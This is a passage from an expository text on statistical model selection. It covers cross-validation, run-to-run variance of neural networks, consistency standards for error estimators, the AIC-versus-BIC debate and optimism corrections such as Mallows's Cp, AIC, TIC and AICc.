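| Held-out score from the single split | 2,050 |
| Average over splits | 2,040 |
| Weighted average | 1,940 |
| Bayesian version | 1,925 |

The best of these improves on ordinary cross-validation by about 6%, a modest gain, and Pan and colleagues chose this split as an example where their method beats both alternatives. The method also estimates the error of a forest trained on 80 records. Anyone who trains on all 300 has no held-out data for testing the resulting predictor.

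If the predictors hardly differ in their true errors, $\hat\tau^2$ is small, and the formula gives nearly all the weight to the average over splits. An estimate of the model's accuracy can then be the best available guess at the accuracy of one predictor, even though it contains nothing specific to that predictor.

### Networks trained once

Training a large neural network can cost millions of dollars, so developers usually train it once and score it on held-out data. The score estimates how good that particular network is. Researchers often also use it to judge whether one architecture or training recipe is better than another, but for that purpose a single network is a sample of size one.

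*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) measured how much results vary between training runs by training the same image generator 25 times on the same data with different random seeds. It scored each network by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). The average score was 34.7. The standard deviation was 0.14 between sets of images from one network and 0.44 between the averages of the 25 networks, about three times as large. Larger networks and longer training barely reduced the relative spread, which stayed at 1 to 2% of the score. FID compares whole sets of images, so it isn't an expected loss in the sense used here, but the same reasoning applies. Generating more images from one network gives a more precise score for that network, but no information about how the next training run would turn out.

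Results for language models differ on how much accuracy varies between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter network. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) used eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter network and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the order of the training data stayed the same. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five smaller sizes and found that accuracy was mostly stable, apart from two outliers among the 50 runs. But networks with nearly the same accuracy often gave different answers to the same question, with agreement only about halfway between chance and perfect.

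Two networks can have different test scores but the same true error. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, so most of the variation came from which test images a network happened to get right. However, Jordan did find real differences between runs when fine-tuning a large version of BERT.

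These experiments change the seed and sometimes the order of the data, but not the training examples. $R_n$ also averages over training sets, so the experiments capture only part of the variation around it. Eve and colleagues point out another limit: averaging the scores of several runs on a fixed split reduces the noise from the seeds but not the error from the choice of test examples, because all the runs share one test set.

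For the largest networks, even a few repeats may be too expensive. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper substitute in the last few checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) of a single run. They trained 20 networks with a billion parameters each, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the final checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for the initial weights and 0.86 for the data order. A developer with a single run can therefore roughly estimate how noisy a benchmark is, but can't tell whether that run scored unusually well by chance.

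## Why choosing a model can be treated as an estimation problem

An analyst who has to choose between predicting the sample mean and always predicting 0 doesn't know $\mu$, and must use data to find out which expected error is lower. According to Lin, everyone who chooses a model for prediction is in this position. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. To choose among models for prediction, one needs to know how well each of them would predict.
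2. With IID data, how well a model predicts is a definite quantity, $R_n(M,\theta)$.
3. This quantity depends on the world $\theta$, which the analyst doesn't know. That makes it an estimand, like the mean price of a house.
4. Statisticians judge an estimator by how reliable it is in each world of $\Theta$.
5. They can judge estimators of $R_n(M,\theta)$ in the same way, so model selection is an extension of the classical theory of estimation.

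Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of expected error. Step 1 can be disputed because not everyone who selects a model wants the best predictor, and step 4 can be disputed because it leaves open where $\Theta$ comes from.

If the argument is right, a score such as Akaike's criterion is an estimate of $R_n$, and we can measure its error. To do this, we simulate data from a known distribution, calculate $R_n$ and compare it with the score. This test would make little sense if the score only reflected our preference for some balance between fit and simplicity.

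Lin names two differences from the classical theory. The estimand is the accuracy of a model instead of, say, a mean, and $\Theta$ is larger. A classical statistician might assume that prices follow a normal distribution, so that two numbers describe each world. Lin's assumptions are much weaker, and no finite list of parameters can describe all the worlds they allow.

A third difference is that the mean price $\mu$ stays fixed as we collect more sales, while the target of Lin's estimator changes. The estimator uses $n$ data points to estimate the expected error for training sets of size $n$, and that error follows the model's learning curve. It soon settles near $\sigma^2$ for the sample mean, but for least squares with 20 features it becomes infinite before it settles.

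### A ladder of standards

Lin ranks the standards for such estimators. Let $\hat R$ be an estimate of $R_n(M,\theta)$ from $n$ data points. From weakest to strongest, the standards are:

- *Asymptotic unbiasedness*: in every world of $\Theta$, the average of $\hat R$ minus $R_n(M,\theta)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows.
- *Pointwise consistency*: pick any tolerance $\epsilon>0$ and any probability $1-\alpha$ below 1. For every world there is a sample size $n_0$ such that, whenever $n\ge n_0$, the estimate lies within $\epsilon$ of $R_n(M,\theta)$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
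- *Consistency at the $\sqrt n$ rate*: the estimate is pointwise consistent, and its error shrinks about as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, as the error of a sample mean does.
- *Uniform consistency*: the definition is that of pointwise consistency, except that one $n_0$ has to work in every world of $\Theta$.

With a pointwise guarantee, $n_0$ may depend on the unknown world, so the analyst knows only that some amount of data would be enough. A uniform guarantee lets the analyst work out $n_0$ in advance.

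The sample-mean model shows the difference. Its leave-one-out estimate, $\frac{n}{n-1}s^2$, is too high on average by $\sigma^2/(n(n-1))$, which is 0.003 at $n=20$ and $\sigma=1$ and shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the estimate is asymptotically unbiased. For normal data, its standard deviation is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$, so it is also consistent at the $\sqrt n$ rate. Getting within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability takes about 3,100 outcomes if $\sigma=1$, 49,000 if $\sigma=2$ and 31 million if $\sigma=10$. If $\sigma$ has no upper limit, no single sample size is enough for every $\sigma$.

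A better estimator wouldn't help. Suppose we draw 1,000 outcomes with $\sigma=100$ and another 1,000 with $\sigma=100.1$. The two data sets are practically impossible to tell apart, but the expected errors are about 10,010 and 10,030, so no estimate can be within 0.05 of both. The same problem arises with a larger sample if we choose two values of $\sigma$ that are larger and closer together in relative terms.

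Now suppose the analyst knows that all outcomes lie in an interval of length 1. In every world that satisfies this assumption, the variance of the estimate is at most about $1/(4n)$. By Chebyshev's inequality, 2,010 outcomes are enough for the same tolerance and probability in all these worlds, and a similar calculation works for any other tolerance. The assumption about $\Theta$ therefore makes the leave-one-out estimate uniformly consistent without any change to the estimator.

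(Part of the trouble in the unbounded case is the fixed tolerance, since 0.05 is a strict demand when the expected error is 10,000. If we state the tolerance as a percentage of $R_n$, one sample size works for all normal distributions. It still fails once $\Theta$ includes worlds with rare, enormous outcomes, because a sample of any given size can easily miss them.)

The properties on this ladder are not strictly ordered by logical strength. An estimator that uses only the first $\sqrt n$ outcomes can be uniformly consistent when outcomes are bounded, yet it converges more slowly than the $\sqrt n$ rate. A consistent estimator can stay biased however large the sample, if it sometimes gives a wild answer that grows as its probability shrinks. Conversely, Lin notes that an asymptotically unbiased estimator is pointwise consistent if its variance goes to zero in every world.

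An estimator that meets demanding standards may still be useless for choosing a model. The training error of the sample mean underestimates its expected error by $2\sigma^2/n$ on average. This gap vanishes as $n$ grows, so training error meets every standard that the leave-one-out estimate meets here. But at $n=20$ and $\sigma=1$ the gap is 0.10, which is larger than the difference in expected error between the sample mean and always predicting 0, whether $\mu$ is 0.3 or 0.1. An analyst who chooses by training error will pick the sample mean every time.

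Lin (2025) adds that, when using the ladder, an inference method is justified only if it meets the highest standard achievable in the problem at hand. *A Plea for History and Philosophy of Statistics and Machine Learning* traces this idea to a 1936 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, two founders of the theory of hypothesis testing. When the hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads is at most 1/2, one test has the lowest possible error probability for every chance above 1/2. No test has the lowest possible error probability for every alternative when the hypothesis is that the chance is exactly 1/2, so Neyman and Pearson relaxed the strict standard only for that problem.

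Under this norm, an analyst with bounded outcomes should insist on uniform consistency for the sample-mean model, while an analyst without a bound can accept a weaker standard. According to Lin, Akaike proved under certain assumptions that his criterion meets the lowest standard in the ranking, and more recent work has shown that some forms of cross-validation meet the third. Lin admits that the norm is incomplete until someone settles which standards belong in the ranking.

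### When the aim is the true model

Some analysts want to know which model is true. The best-known criterion for this purpose is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. Like Akaike's criterion (AIC), it starts from the likelihood $L$, the probability that the best-fitting member of the family gives to the observed data, and adds a penalty for the number $k$ of adjustable parameters:

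$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\log L+2k,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+k\log n$$

The analyst picks the model with the lowest criterion value. BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison, which averages the likelihood over all members of the model family, weighted by a prior, instead of using only the best-fitting member. Its penalty is larger than AIC's from a sample size of $n=8$ onwards and keeps growing with $n$.

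For our two models, with normal outcomes and $\sigma=1$, AIC selects the sample mean if $n\bar Y_n^2$ is above 2, and BIC selects it if $n\bar Y_n^2$ is above $\log n$. If $\mu=0$, AIC wrongly selects the sample mean in 16% of samples, whatever the sample size. BIC does so in 8% of samples at $n=20$, 2% at $n=200$ and 0.02% at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. Unlike AIC, BIC is consistent for model selection, meaning that if one of the models is true, the probability that BIC selects the smallest true one tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

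Finding the true model doesn't guarantee good predictions, since always predicting 0 can beat the sample mean even when $\mu$ isn't 0. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, makes the same point for regression. Let the outcome depend on two inputs, each with variance 1 and with correlation $\rho$ between them, and let $\beta_2$ be the coefficient of the second. Leaving out the second input makes the model false, but improves its predictions on average if

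$$\sigma^2>n\,\beta_2^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta_2=0.3$, the false model predicts better with up to 11 data points if the inputs are uncorrelated, and with up to 58 if their correlation is 0.9. When the correlation is 0.9, the first input already carries most of the information in the second, so with 58 or fewer data points, estimating another coefficient adds more error than it removes.

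Shmueli argues more broadly that researchers should work differently from start to finish depending on whether they want to explain or predict. One team studied 461 coin auctions on eBay to find out what affects the final price. They kept variables with statistically insignificant coefficients because theory gave a reason to include them, and left out the number of bids because bidders' choices determine it. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction would use the number of bids so far. In the Netflix contest to predict film ratings, the winning team found that data on actors and directors didn't improve their predictions, though explaining viewers' tastes would require such data.

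For an explanatory study, then, $R_n(M,\theta)$ is the wrong estimand. This limits Lin's argument without refuting it, since step 1 covers only choosing models for prediction. Estimation may still be the right way to think about choosing models for other purposes. Shmueli quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that AIC and BIC "provide estimates of different things": AIC estimates a model family's predictive accuracy, and BIC estimates its average likelihood. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which criterion is better until we have said which quantity we want to estimate.

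Sober sees support in Akaike's work for *instrumentalism*, the view that scientists may value a theory for its predictions whether or not it is true. Scientists often keep models they know are false. Nobody believes that houses sell for exactly the asking price on average, but an analyst with data on 20 sales may do best to predict a gap of 0. An instrumentalist finds this reasonable because the analyst is claiming that the model will predict well, not that $\mu$ is 0.

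### Can one criterion do both jobs?

It would be convenient to have a criterion that finds the true model, as BIC eventually does, and predicts as well as AIC. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that this is impossible in regression if we compare criteria by their worst case. Suppose the analyst selects a model, fits it and predicts. The excess error is the expected squared error minus the unavoidable $\sigma^2$. If the analyst always uses the sample mean, the excess is $1/n$ in every world. The table gives the largest excess over all values of $\mu$, multiplied by $n$, when a criterion chooses between the sample mean and 0:

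| $n$ | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 20,000 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 7.7 |

AIC's worst-case risk stays within a constant factor of $1/n$, the best possible rate. BIC's worst-case risk exceeds that rate by a factor that grows without limit as $n$ increases, and Yang's theorem shows that the same is true of every consistent criterion.

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, give the proof for a case like ours. For simplicity, we assume that $\mu$ can't be negative and that the criterion selects the sample mean when $\sqrt n\,\bar Y_n$ is above some threshold $c_n$. If $\mu=0$, then $\sqrt n\,\bar Y_n$ has a standard normal distribution for every $n$, so the chance of wrongly selecting the sample mean goes to zero only if $c_n$ grows without limit. If instead $\mu=c_n/(2\sqrt n)$, then $\sqrt n\,\bar Y_n$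 is centred on $c_n/2$ and, once $c_n$ is large, almost always falls below the threshold. The analyst then predicts 0, with an excess error of $\mu^2=c_n^2/(4n)$. Multiplied by $n$, this is $c_n^2/4$, which also grows without limit. Criteria of other forms do no better, because comparing the mean with a threshold is the most powerful test for this problem.

Casella and Consonni accept the theorem but object to its worst cases. The troublesome value of $\mu$ changes with $n$ so that it is always one where the criterion tends to choose the wrong model. At these values the data distinguish the two models very well, and if $\mu$ were three times as large, the same criterion would almost always choose correctly. They call such cases pathological and would leave them out when judging a criterion.

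Although the sequence of worlds is contrived, each world in it is ordinary. At $n=200$, BIC does worst when $\mu$ is about 0.17, which isn't a strange value for a mean. To exclude it, the analyst would need a reason other than a preference for BIC to think that the actual world isn't like that. The disagreement is about the order of quantifiers, as with pointwise and uniform consistency. In any one world where $\mu$ isn't 0, BIC will select the sample mean nearly every time once $n$ is large enough, and will then predict just as well. Yang's theorem concerns guarantees that hold in all worlds at the same $n$.

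van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, trace the weakness of Bayesian methods to the fact that the best model changes with the sample size. They predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* character by character, with one model that looks at the previous character and another that looks at the previous two. The simpler model did better for the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits of logarithmic loss. After that the other model predicted better. But Bayesian averaging weighs models by their total loss so far, so it kept following the simpler one until the other had made up the whole deficit, at about 310,000 characters.

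Van Erven and colleagues propose the *switch distribution*, which puts prior probabilities on sequences of models, such as "the simple one up to some point, then the complex one". Its predictions shift to the better model soon after the two models' learning curves cross. They prove that selecting models this way is consistent under certain conditions, and that in several settings the predictions converge at the best possible rate.

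This seems to contradict Yang. They suspect, but have not proved, that this is because they add up the excess error over all sample sizes from 1 to $n$ in one fixed world, whereas Yang's theorem allows the worst world to be different at each $n$. van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, later studied the error at a single sample size, for a choice between two models where one contains the other. The switch criterion misses the best rate by a factor of about $\log\log n$, compared with $\log n$ for BIC. At a million data points these are 2.6 and 13.8, so a consistent criterion can come close to the best rate even though Yang's theorem still holds.

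The choice between AIC and BIC also depends on what the analyst assumes about the candidate families. According to results by Shibata and Shao that Lin cites, AIC achieves the optimal rate of convergence and BIC does not if no candidate family contains the best predictive curve. If one does contain it, the reverse holds. These results concern the rate in each case separately, so they don't conflict with Yang's theorem about worst cases. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) gives a method for judging from the data which case applies, and choosing between AIC and BIC on that basis can be asymptotically efficient in both. However, *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models in which the larger one predicts better, but BIC selects the smaller one with a probability that tends to 1.

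These results all concern the quality of the analyst's final predictor, whereas Lin's 2024 argument concerns how accurately each model's expected error is estimated. BIC may select models well in some settings, but it estimates expected error poorly. Akaike chose AIC's penalty to remove the bias from this estimate, and at $n=200$ BIC's penalty is 2.6 times as large.

### Simplicity

Both criteria penalize extra parameters. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, thinks that when Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster introduced Akaike's work to philosophers in 1994, they went too far in treating this kind of penalty as a mathematical reason to prefer simple theories in science. AIC corrects only for the tendency of flexible models to fit random noise in the data. The choice between Copernicus's and Ptolemy's astronomy didn't depend on noise in this way, so AIC's penalty can't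 settle it.

Akaike's derivation estimates how well each model would do on average over all the data sets that might have come up. The number of parameters appears in the result without any assumption that the world is simple or any general preference for simpler models. If a coin lands heads between 43 and 57 times in 100 tosses, AIC favours a fixed chance of 1/2 over a chance fitted to the data, because the fitted value would probably do worse on other tosses of the coin.

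Norton also shows that one can cheat AIC by fitting a model with two parameters and then declaring the second one fixed at its fitted value. On paper this is a new model with one parameter. It fits equally well and gets a smaller penalty, so AIC ranks it higher. Norton concludes that AIC cannot measure what is really simple.

In the estimation view, a model includes its fitting procedure. Both versions use the data to set both parameters, so they produce the same predictor from every data set and must have the same expected error. AIC nevertheless gives two different estimates of that error, and the lower one is wrong because it does not account for part of the fitting.

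I find Norton less convincing when he argues that AIC should be justified by truth and not by predictive accuracy. He reasons that the derivation assumes the true distribution belongs to the model, in which case the true distribution has the best average performance. But the analyst can use only a fitted distribution, and Norton's own calculation averages over the fitted values. With little data, a false model can have a better average than the true one, as always predicting 0 does when $\mu=0.1$. And if the aim were to find the true model, AIC's 16% rate of false selections would be a serious defect, because it doesn't go away with more data.

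Norton's example from archaeology is more convincing. Someone who maps the bone fragments at a site may want to know whether they came from one source or two. There are no further fragments to predict, so a criterion that estimates predictive accuracy doesn't address that question.

### Whose assumptions?

Norton holds that facts about a domain license the inferences made in it. If the facts are different, an inference is unwarranted, whatever the analyst believed. Lin instead evaluates a method relative to what the analyst assumes. Epistemologists have long debated this kind of difference. *Internalists* hold that whether a belief or method is justified depends only on things a person can in principle recognize by reflection, such as their own assumptions. *Externalists* hold that it also depends on outside facts, such as how often the method succeeds.

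In *Thinking about Statistics* (2023), the philosopher Jun Otsuka reads classical statistics as externalist, because statisticians justify a method by its reliability, which depends on the actual world. He reads model selection as pragmatist, because its users value models for being useful. Lin agrees that model selection is pragmatist but denies that classical statistics is externalist, because the formal definitions of unbiasedness, consistency and similar standards refer to every world in $\Theta$ without giving the actual one a special role. If $\Theta$ is the set of worlds compatible with the analyst's assumptions, then whether an estimator meets a standard is a mathematical question, which the analyst can in principle answer without knowing which world is actual.

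If we let $\Theta$ contain only the actual world, this would become an externalist theory, and its standards would be useless as a guide. For example, if a model's expected error were actually 1.05, the perfect estimator would ignore the data and always report 1.05, but the analyst would have no way of recognizing it.

The two readings require the same calculations, but they can lead to different verdicts when an assumption is false. The analyst with 21 months of sales from a rising market assumes that the data are IID and so gets a leave-one-out estimate that is far too low for next month. On Lin's reading, the analyst's method was reliable in every world they considered possible, and the fault lies in the assumption, whereas on an externalist reading the estimate was never justified.

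Lin's reading helps someone picking a model see what to report. A report that model $A$ had a lower cross-validation error than model $B$ is incomplete without the assumptions under which that error is a good estimate. Colleagues can then check whether they share those assumptions, and Lin allows $\Theta$ to represent the common ground of a whole research group. But consistency across $\Theta$ can't show that the actual world is in $\Theta$. To find that out, the analyst with the 21 months of sales would have to plot prices against time.

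## Correcting the training error: Mallows's Cp and Akaike's criterion

A model's training error is on average lower than its error on new data. The expected difference is called the model's *optimism*. If we can work it out, we can add it to the training error and still use all the data for fitting.

For the model that predicts the sample mean, we can calculate the optimism exactly. The training error is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their own mean, and for any data set

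$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(Y_i-\bar Y_n)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(Y_i-\mu)^2-(\bar Y_n-\mu)^2$$

The first term on the right has expectation $\sigma^2$ and the second has expectation $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected training error is $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$. The expected error on a new outcome is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, so the optimism is $2\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma=1$ and $n=20$, the training error averages 0.95, and adding the optimism of 0.10 gives the expected error on a new outcome, 1.05.

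The factor of 2 arises because chance moves the sample mean away from $\mu$ and towards the training outcomes. This lowers the training error by $\sigma^2/n$ on average and raises the error on new outcomes by the same amount.

### More coefficients

Least squares with $k$ coefficients works the same way. The noise in $n$ outcomes can point in $n$ independent directions, and the fit absorbs $k$ of them. On average this lowers the training error by $k\sigma^2/n$ and raises the error on new outcomes at the same inputs by $k\sigma^2/n$. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write the resulting estimate, which Mallows published in 1973, as

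$$C_p=\text{training error}+\frac{2k\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose the prices of the 47 Portland houses scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of 60,000 dollars. Each coefficient then adds $2\times3600/47$, or about 153 squared thousands of dollars, to $C_p$. The polynomial of degree 5 has four more coefficients than the line, so its $C_p$ is lower only if it reduces the training error by more than 613.

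The correction also works if no line can follow the true curve. The misfit adds equally to the training error and to the error on new outcomes at the same inputs, so the difference between them stays at $2k\sigma^2/n$. But the correction requires $\sigma^2$, which the analyst usually estimates from the largest candidate model. Cavanaugh, Davies and Neath state in *Discrepancy-Based Model Selection Criteria Using Cross Validation* that a rescaled $C_p$ is then exactly unbiased if this largest model contains the true model.

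### Models without coefficients to count

Some models have no coefficients. One could predict the price of a house by averaging the prices of the five houses closest to it in size. A formula that Bradley Efron published in 1986 covers such cases. Let $y_i$ be a training outcome, $\hat f(x_i)$ the prediction at its input, and $\tilde y_i$ a new outcome at the same input. If we expand the two squared errors, the terms in $\hat f(x_i)^2$ cancel, and so do the averages of $\tilde y_i^2$ and $y_i^2$. What remains is

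$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[y_i\hat f(x_i)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde y_i\hat f(x_i)\big]=2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big)$$

The last step uses the fact that the new outcome is independent of the prediction. Averaging over the training points gives

$$\text{optimism}=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big)$$

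So optimism under squared error depends on how strongly each outcome pulls its own prediction towards itself. The formula holds for any fitting procedure. Dividing the sum of covariances by $\sigma^2$ gives the model's *degrees of freedom*, which equals $k$ for least squares. When the model averages over five houses, each training house's outcome has a weight of one fifth in its own prediction, so the 47 houses give $47/5=9.4$ degrees of freedom. For the lasso with normal noise, the degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients.

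A single data set isn't enough to calculate these covariances directly. Charles Stein showed that if the noise is normal and the predictions change smoothly with the outcomes, each covariance equals $\sigma^2$ times the expected derivative of $\hat f(x_i)$ with respect to $y_i$. The analyst can calculate the derivative itself from the data. Adding the resulting correction to the training error gives *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*.

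### Akaike's criterion

Hirotugu Akaike worked with models whose predictions are probability distributions. The loss is again the negative log-probability (or log-density) of the new data point. The family has $k$ adjustable parameters, which we collect in a vector $\beta$, and $\hat\beta$ is the maximum likelihood value for the training data $D$. Write $\log L(\beta;D)$ for the logarithm of the probability that member $\beta$ gives to $D$, and let $D'$ be a second data set of the same size from the same world. Akaike's target is

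$$T=\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[-2\log L(\hat\beta(D);D')\big]$$

For IID data, $T$ is $2n$ times the expected error $R_n(M,\theta)$ under this loss. The training counterpart of $T$, $-2\log L(\hat\beta;D)$, is too low because $\hat\beta$ was fitted to $D$.

To find out how much too low, we compare $\hat\beta$ with $\beta^*$, the member of the family that would predict best in world $\theta$. On the training data, $\hat\beta$ fits at least as well as $\beta^*$ by definition. The log-likelihood is flat at its peak $\hat\beta$, so in a second-order expansion around the peak only the curvature matters:

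$$\log L(\beta^*;D)\approx\log L(\hat\beta;D)-\tfrac12Q,\qquad Q=n(\hat\beta-\beta^*)^\top J(\hat\beta-\beta^*)$$

where the matrix $J$ is the downward curvature of the log-likelihood per data point. On new data, $\beta^*$ is better on average. The average log-likelihood of $D'$ peaks at $\beta^*$, so expanding around that point gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}\log L(\hat\beta;D')\approx\mathbb{E}_{D'}\log L(\beta^*;D')-\tfrac12Q$$

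Since $\beta^*$ doesn't depend on the sample, it has the same average log-likelihood on $D$ and on $D'$. The fitted member therefore looks better on the training data than on new data by $Q/2 + Q/2 = Q$.

It remains to find the average of $Q$. In large samples $\hat\beta$ is approximately normal around $\beta^*$. If the family contains the true distribution, its covariance matrix is approximately $J^{-1}/n$, and $Q$ behaves like the sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables. Each has a mean of 1, so the average of $Q$ is $k$, and each fitted parameter costs one unit of log-likelihood. Multiplying by 2 to match the scale of $T$ gives

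$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\log L(\hat\beta;D)+2k$$

We can check this by estimating the mean of normal data with known variance. In this case, $Q=n(\bar Y_n-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$ has mean exactly 1, and the expansions are exact because the log-likelihood is quadratic. For least squares with normal noise of known variance, AIC equals $nC_p/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so the two criteria rank models identically.

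The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- The expansions require a smooth log-likelihood with a single best $\beta^*$, a curvature matrix that has an inverse, and enough data for $\hat\beta$ to lie close to $\beta^*$.
- The two data sets must come from the same distribution, and $D'$ must be independent of the fit.
- The analyst must fit by maximum likelihood.
- The step from $Q$ to $k$ requires the family to contain the truth, or at least a close approximation to it.

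### What the derivation proves

Under suitable conditions, the average difference between AIC and $T$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, so AIC is asymptotically unbiased, which is the lowest standard on Lin's ladder. Training error per data point also meets this standard, as in the sample-mean model. But $T$ is a total over $n$ points, and the bias of total training error stays at $2k$ however large the sample.

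*A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual proofs skip a step. These proofs show that the terms left out of the expansions are almost certainly small in large samples, but this does not make the averages of those terms small. The paper lists six earlier treatments, several of them standard textbooks, that assume the missing step. It gives conditions under which the averages converge, including a limit on how often $\hat\beta$ may land far from $\beta^*$, and its proof also covers data with weak dependence over time.

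The missing step matters even for a fair coin. If 100 tosses all land heads, the maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is 1, and a tail on the next toss has infinite loss. Such a run has a probability of only 1 in $2^{100}$, but that is enough to make $T$ infinite, while the average AIC remains finite. The same argument makes $T$ infinite at every sample size. Restricting the estimate to between 1% and 99% removes the problem.

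The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIC has a small variance. In the earlier example of 20 outcomes with $\sigma=1$ known and $\mu=0.3$, the sample mean predicts slightly better than always predicting 0. The true difference in $T$ between the two models is 0.8, which is also the mean difference in AIC. But the AIC difference has a standard deviation of 3.0, and in about 53% of samples AIC selects the worse model. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, describe such corrections as "correct at best only in expectation".

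### Wrong models and small samples

If the family doesn't contain the truth, $J^{-1}/n$ is no longer the right covariance matrix for $\hat\beta$. Let $K$ be the covariance matrix, for a single data point, of the slope of the log-likelihood at $\beta^*$. The average of $Q$ is then approximately the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $KJ^{-1}$, and the criterion that Takeuchi proposed in 1976 uses it in place of $k$:

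$$\mathrm{TIC}=-2\log L(\hat\beta;D)+2\,\mathrm{tr}(KJ^{-1})$$

If the family contains the truth, $K=J$ and the trace is $k$, which gives AIC again. But suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution with an unknown mean and takes the variance to be 1 when it is really 4. Then $J=1$ and $K=4$, so the correct penalty is 8, while AIC's is only 2. TIC is harder to use because both matrices depend on the true distribution, which is unknown. With 20 parameters, each matrix has 210 distinct entries to estimate, and errors in those estimates make the penalty noisy.

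For small samples, Hurvich and Tsai derived an exact correction in 1989. It applies to linear regression with normal noise when the family contains the truth:

$$\mathrm{AIC}_c=-2\log L(\hat\beta;D)+\frac{2kn}{n-k-1}$$

Here $k$ includes the noise variance as well as the regression coefficients. With 25 data points, a regression on six inputs has $k=8$, and one on twelve inputs has $k=14$. AIC's penalty rises from 16 for the first regression to 28 for the second, while AICc's rises from 25 to 70.

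Cavanaugh and colleagues simulated this case with twelve nested candidate models and an outcome that depended on six inputs. In 1,000 samples of 25 points, AIC chose too many inputs 582 times and AICc 86 times. With 75 points, AIC chose too many 315 times and AICc 211 times.

### New outcomes at the old inputs

$C_p$ and Efron's formula compare the training outcomes with new outcomes at *the same inputs*. For Portland, this means predicting the prices of 47 other houses with exactly the same areas as the first 47. The expected error $R_n(M,\theta)$ concerns a house whose area is a fresh draw. (The quantity $R_X$ from the comparison of a model with its fitted predictor also keeps the training areas fixed, but it tests the predictor on a house with a new area.)

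Same-input error is the right target for some experiments, such as a field trial that will use the same doses of fertilizer next year. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Error*, Turney assumes identical inputs to simplify the mathematics. Turney calls this assumption the theory's main limitation and warns that it may cause the theory to underestimate the error.

The size of the underestimate depends on how many coefficients there are for the amount of data. The table gives the expected errors of least squares with 100 data points, in units of $\sigma^2$, when the truth is linear, the features are normal and there is no intercept:

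| Features | Training error | New outcomes, same inputs | New outcomes, fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.0 |

With 90 features, $C_p$ gives an unbiased estimate of 1.90, but the error on fresh inputs is nearly six times as large. The data barely determine some combinations of coefficients, and errors in these combinations have little effect on predictions at the training inputs but can have a large effect at a new input.

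Hurvich and Tsai's exact result also concerns prediction at the training inputs. AIC's large-sample theorem doesn't distinguish this from prediction at new inputs, because if the number of features $p$ stays fixed and the linear model is correct, the total difference over $n$ points is $\sigma^2p(p+1)/(n-p-1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Rosset and Tibshirani split the difference between fresh-input and same-input error into *excess variance* and *excess bias*. They prove that neither can be negative for least squares, so fresh inputs never make its expected error lower. (This isn't true of every method. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, can have a lower error at fresh inputs if it shrinks them heavily.)

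For normal features, the excess variance has an exact formula, which they add to $C_p$:

$$\mathrm{RCp}=\text{training error}+\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}\left(2+\frac{p+1}{n-p-1}\right)$$

With 20 features and 100 points, this raises the penalty from $0.40\sigma^2$ to $0.45\sigma^2$ and gives the correct average of $1.25\sigma^2$. In their simulations with heavy-tailed features, the true excess variance was well above the formula's value.

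Excess bias is harder to correct. It arises when the true curve isn't in the family, because least squares minimizes the misfit to the curve at the training inputs, and the misfit is often larger elsewhere. $C_p$ doesn't require an estimate of how wrong the model is, but a criterion for fresh inputs does. Rosset and Tibshirani try to estimate the excess bias with the help of leave-one-out cross-validation.

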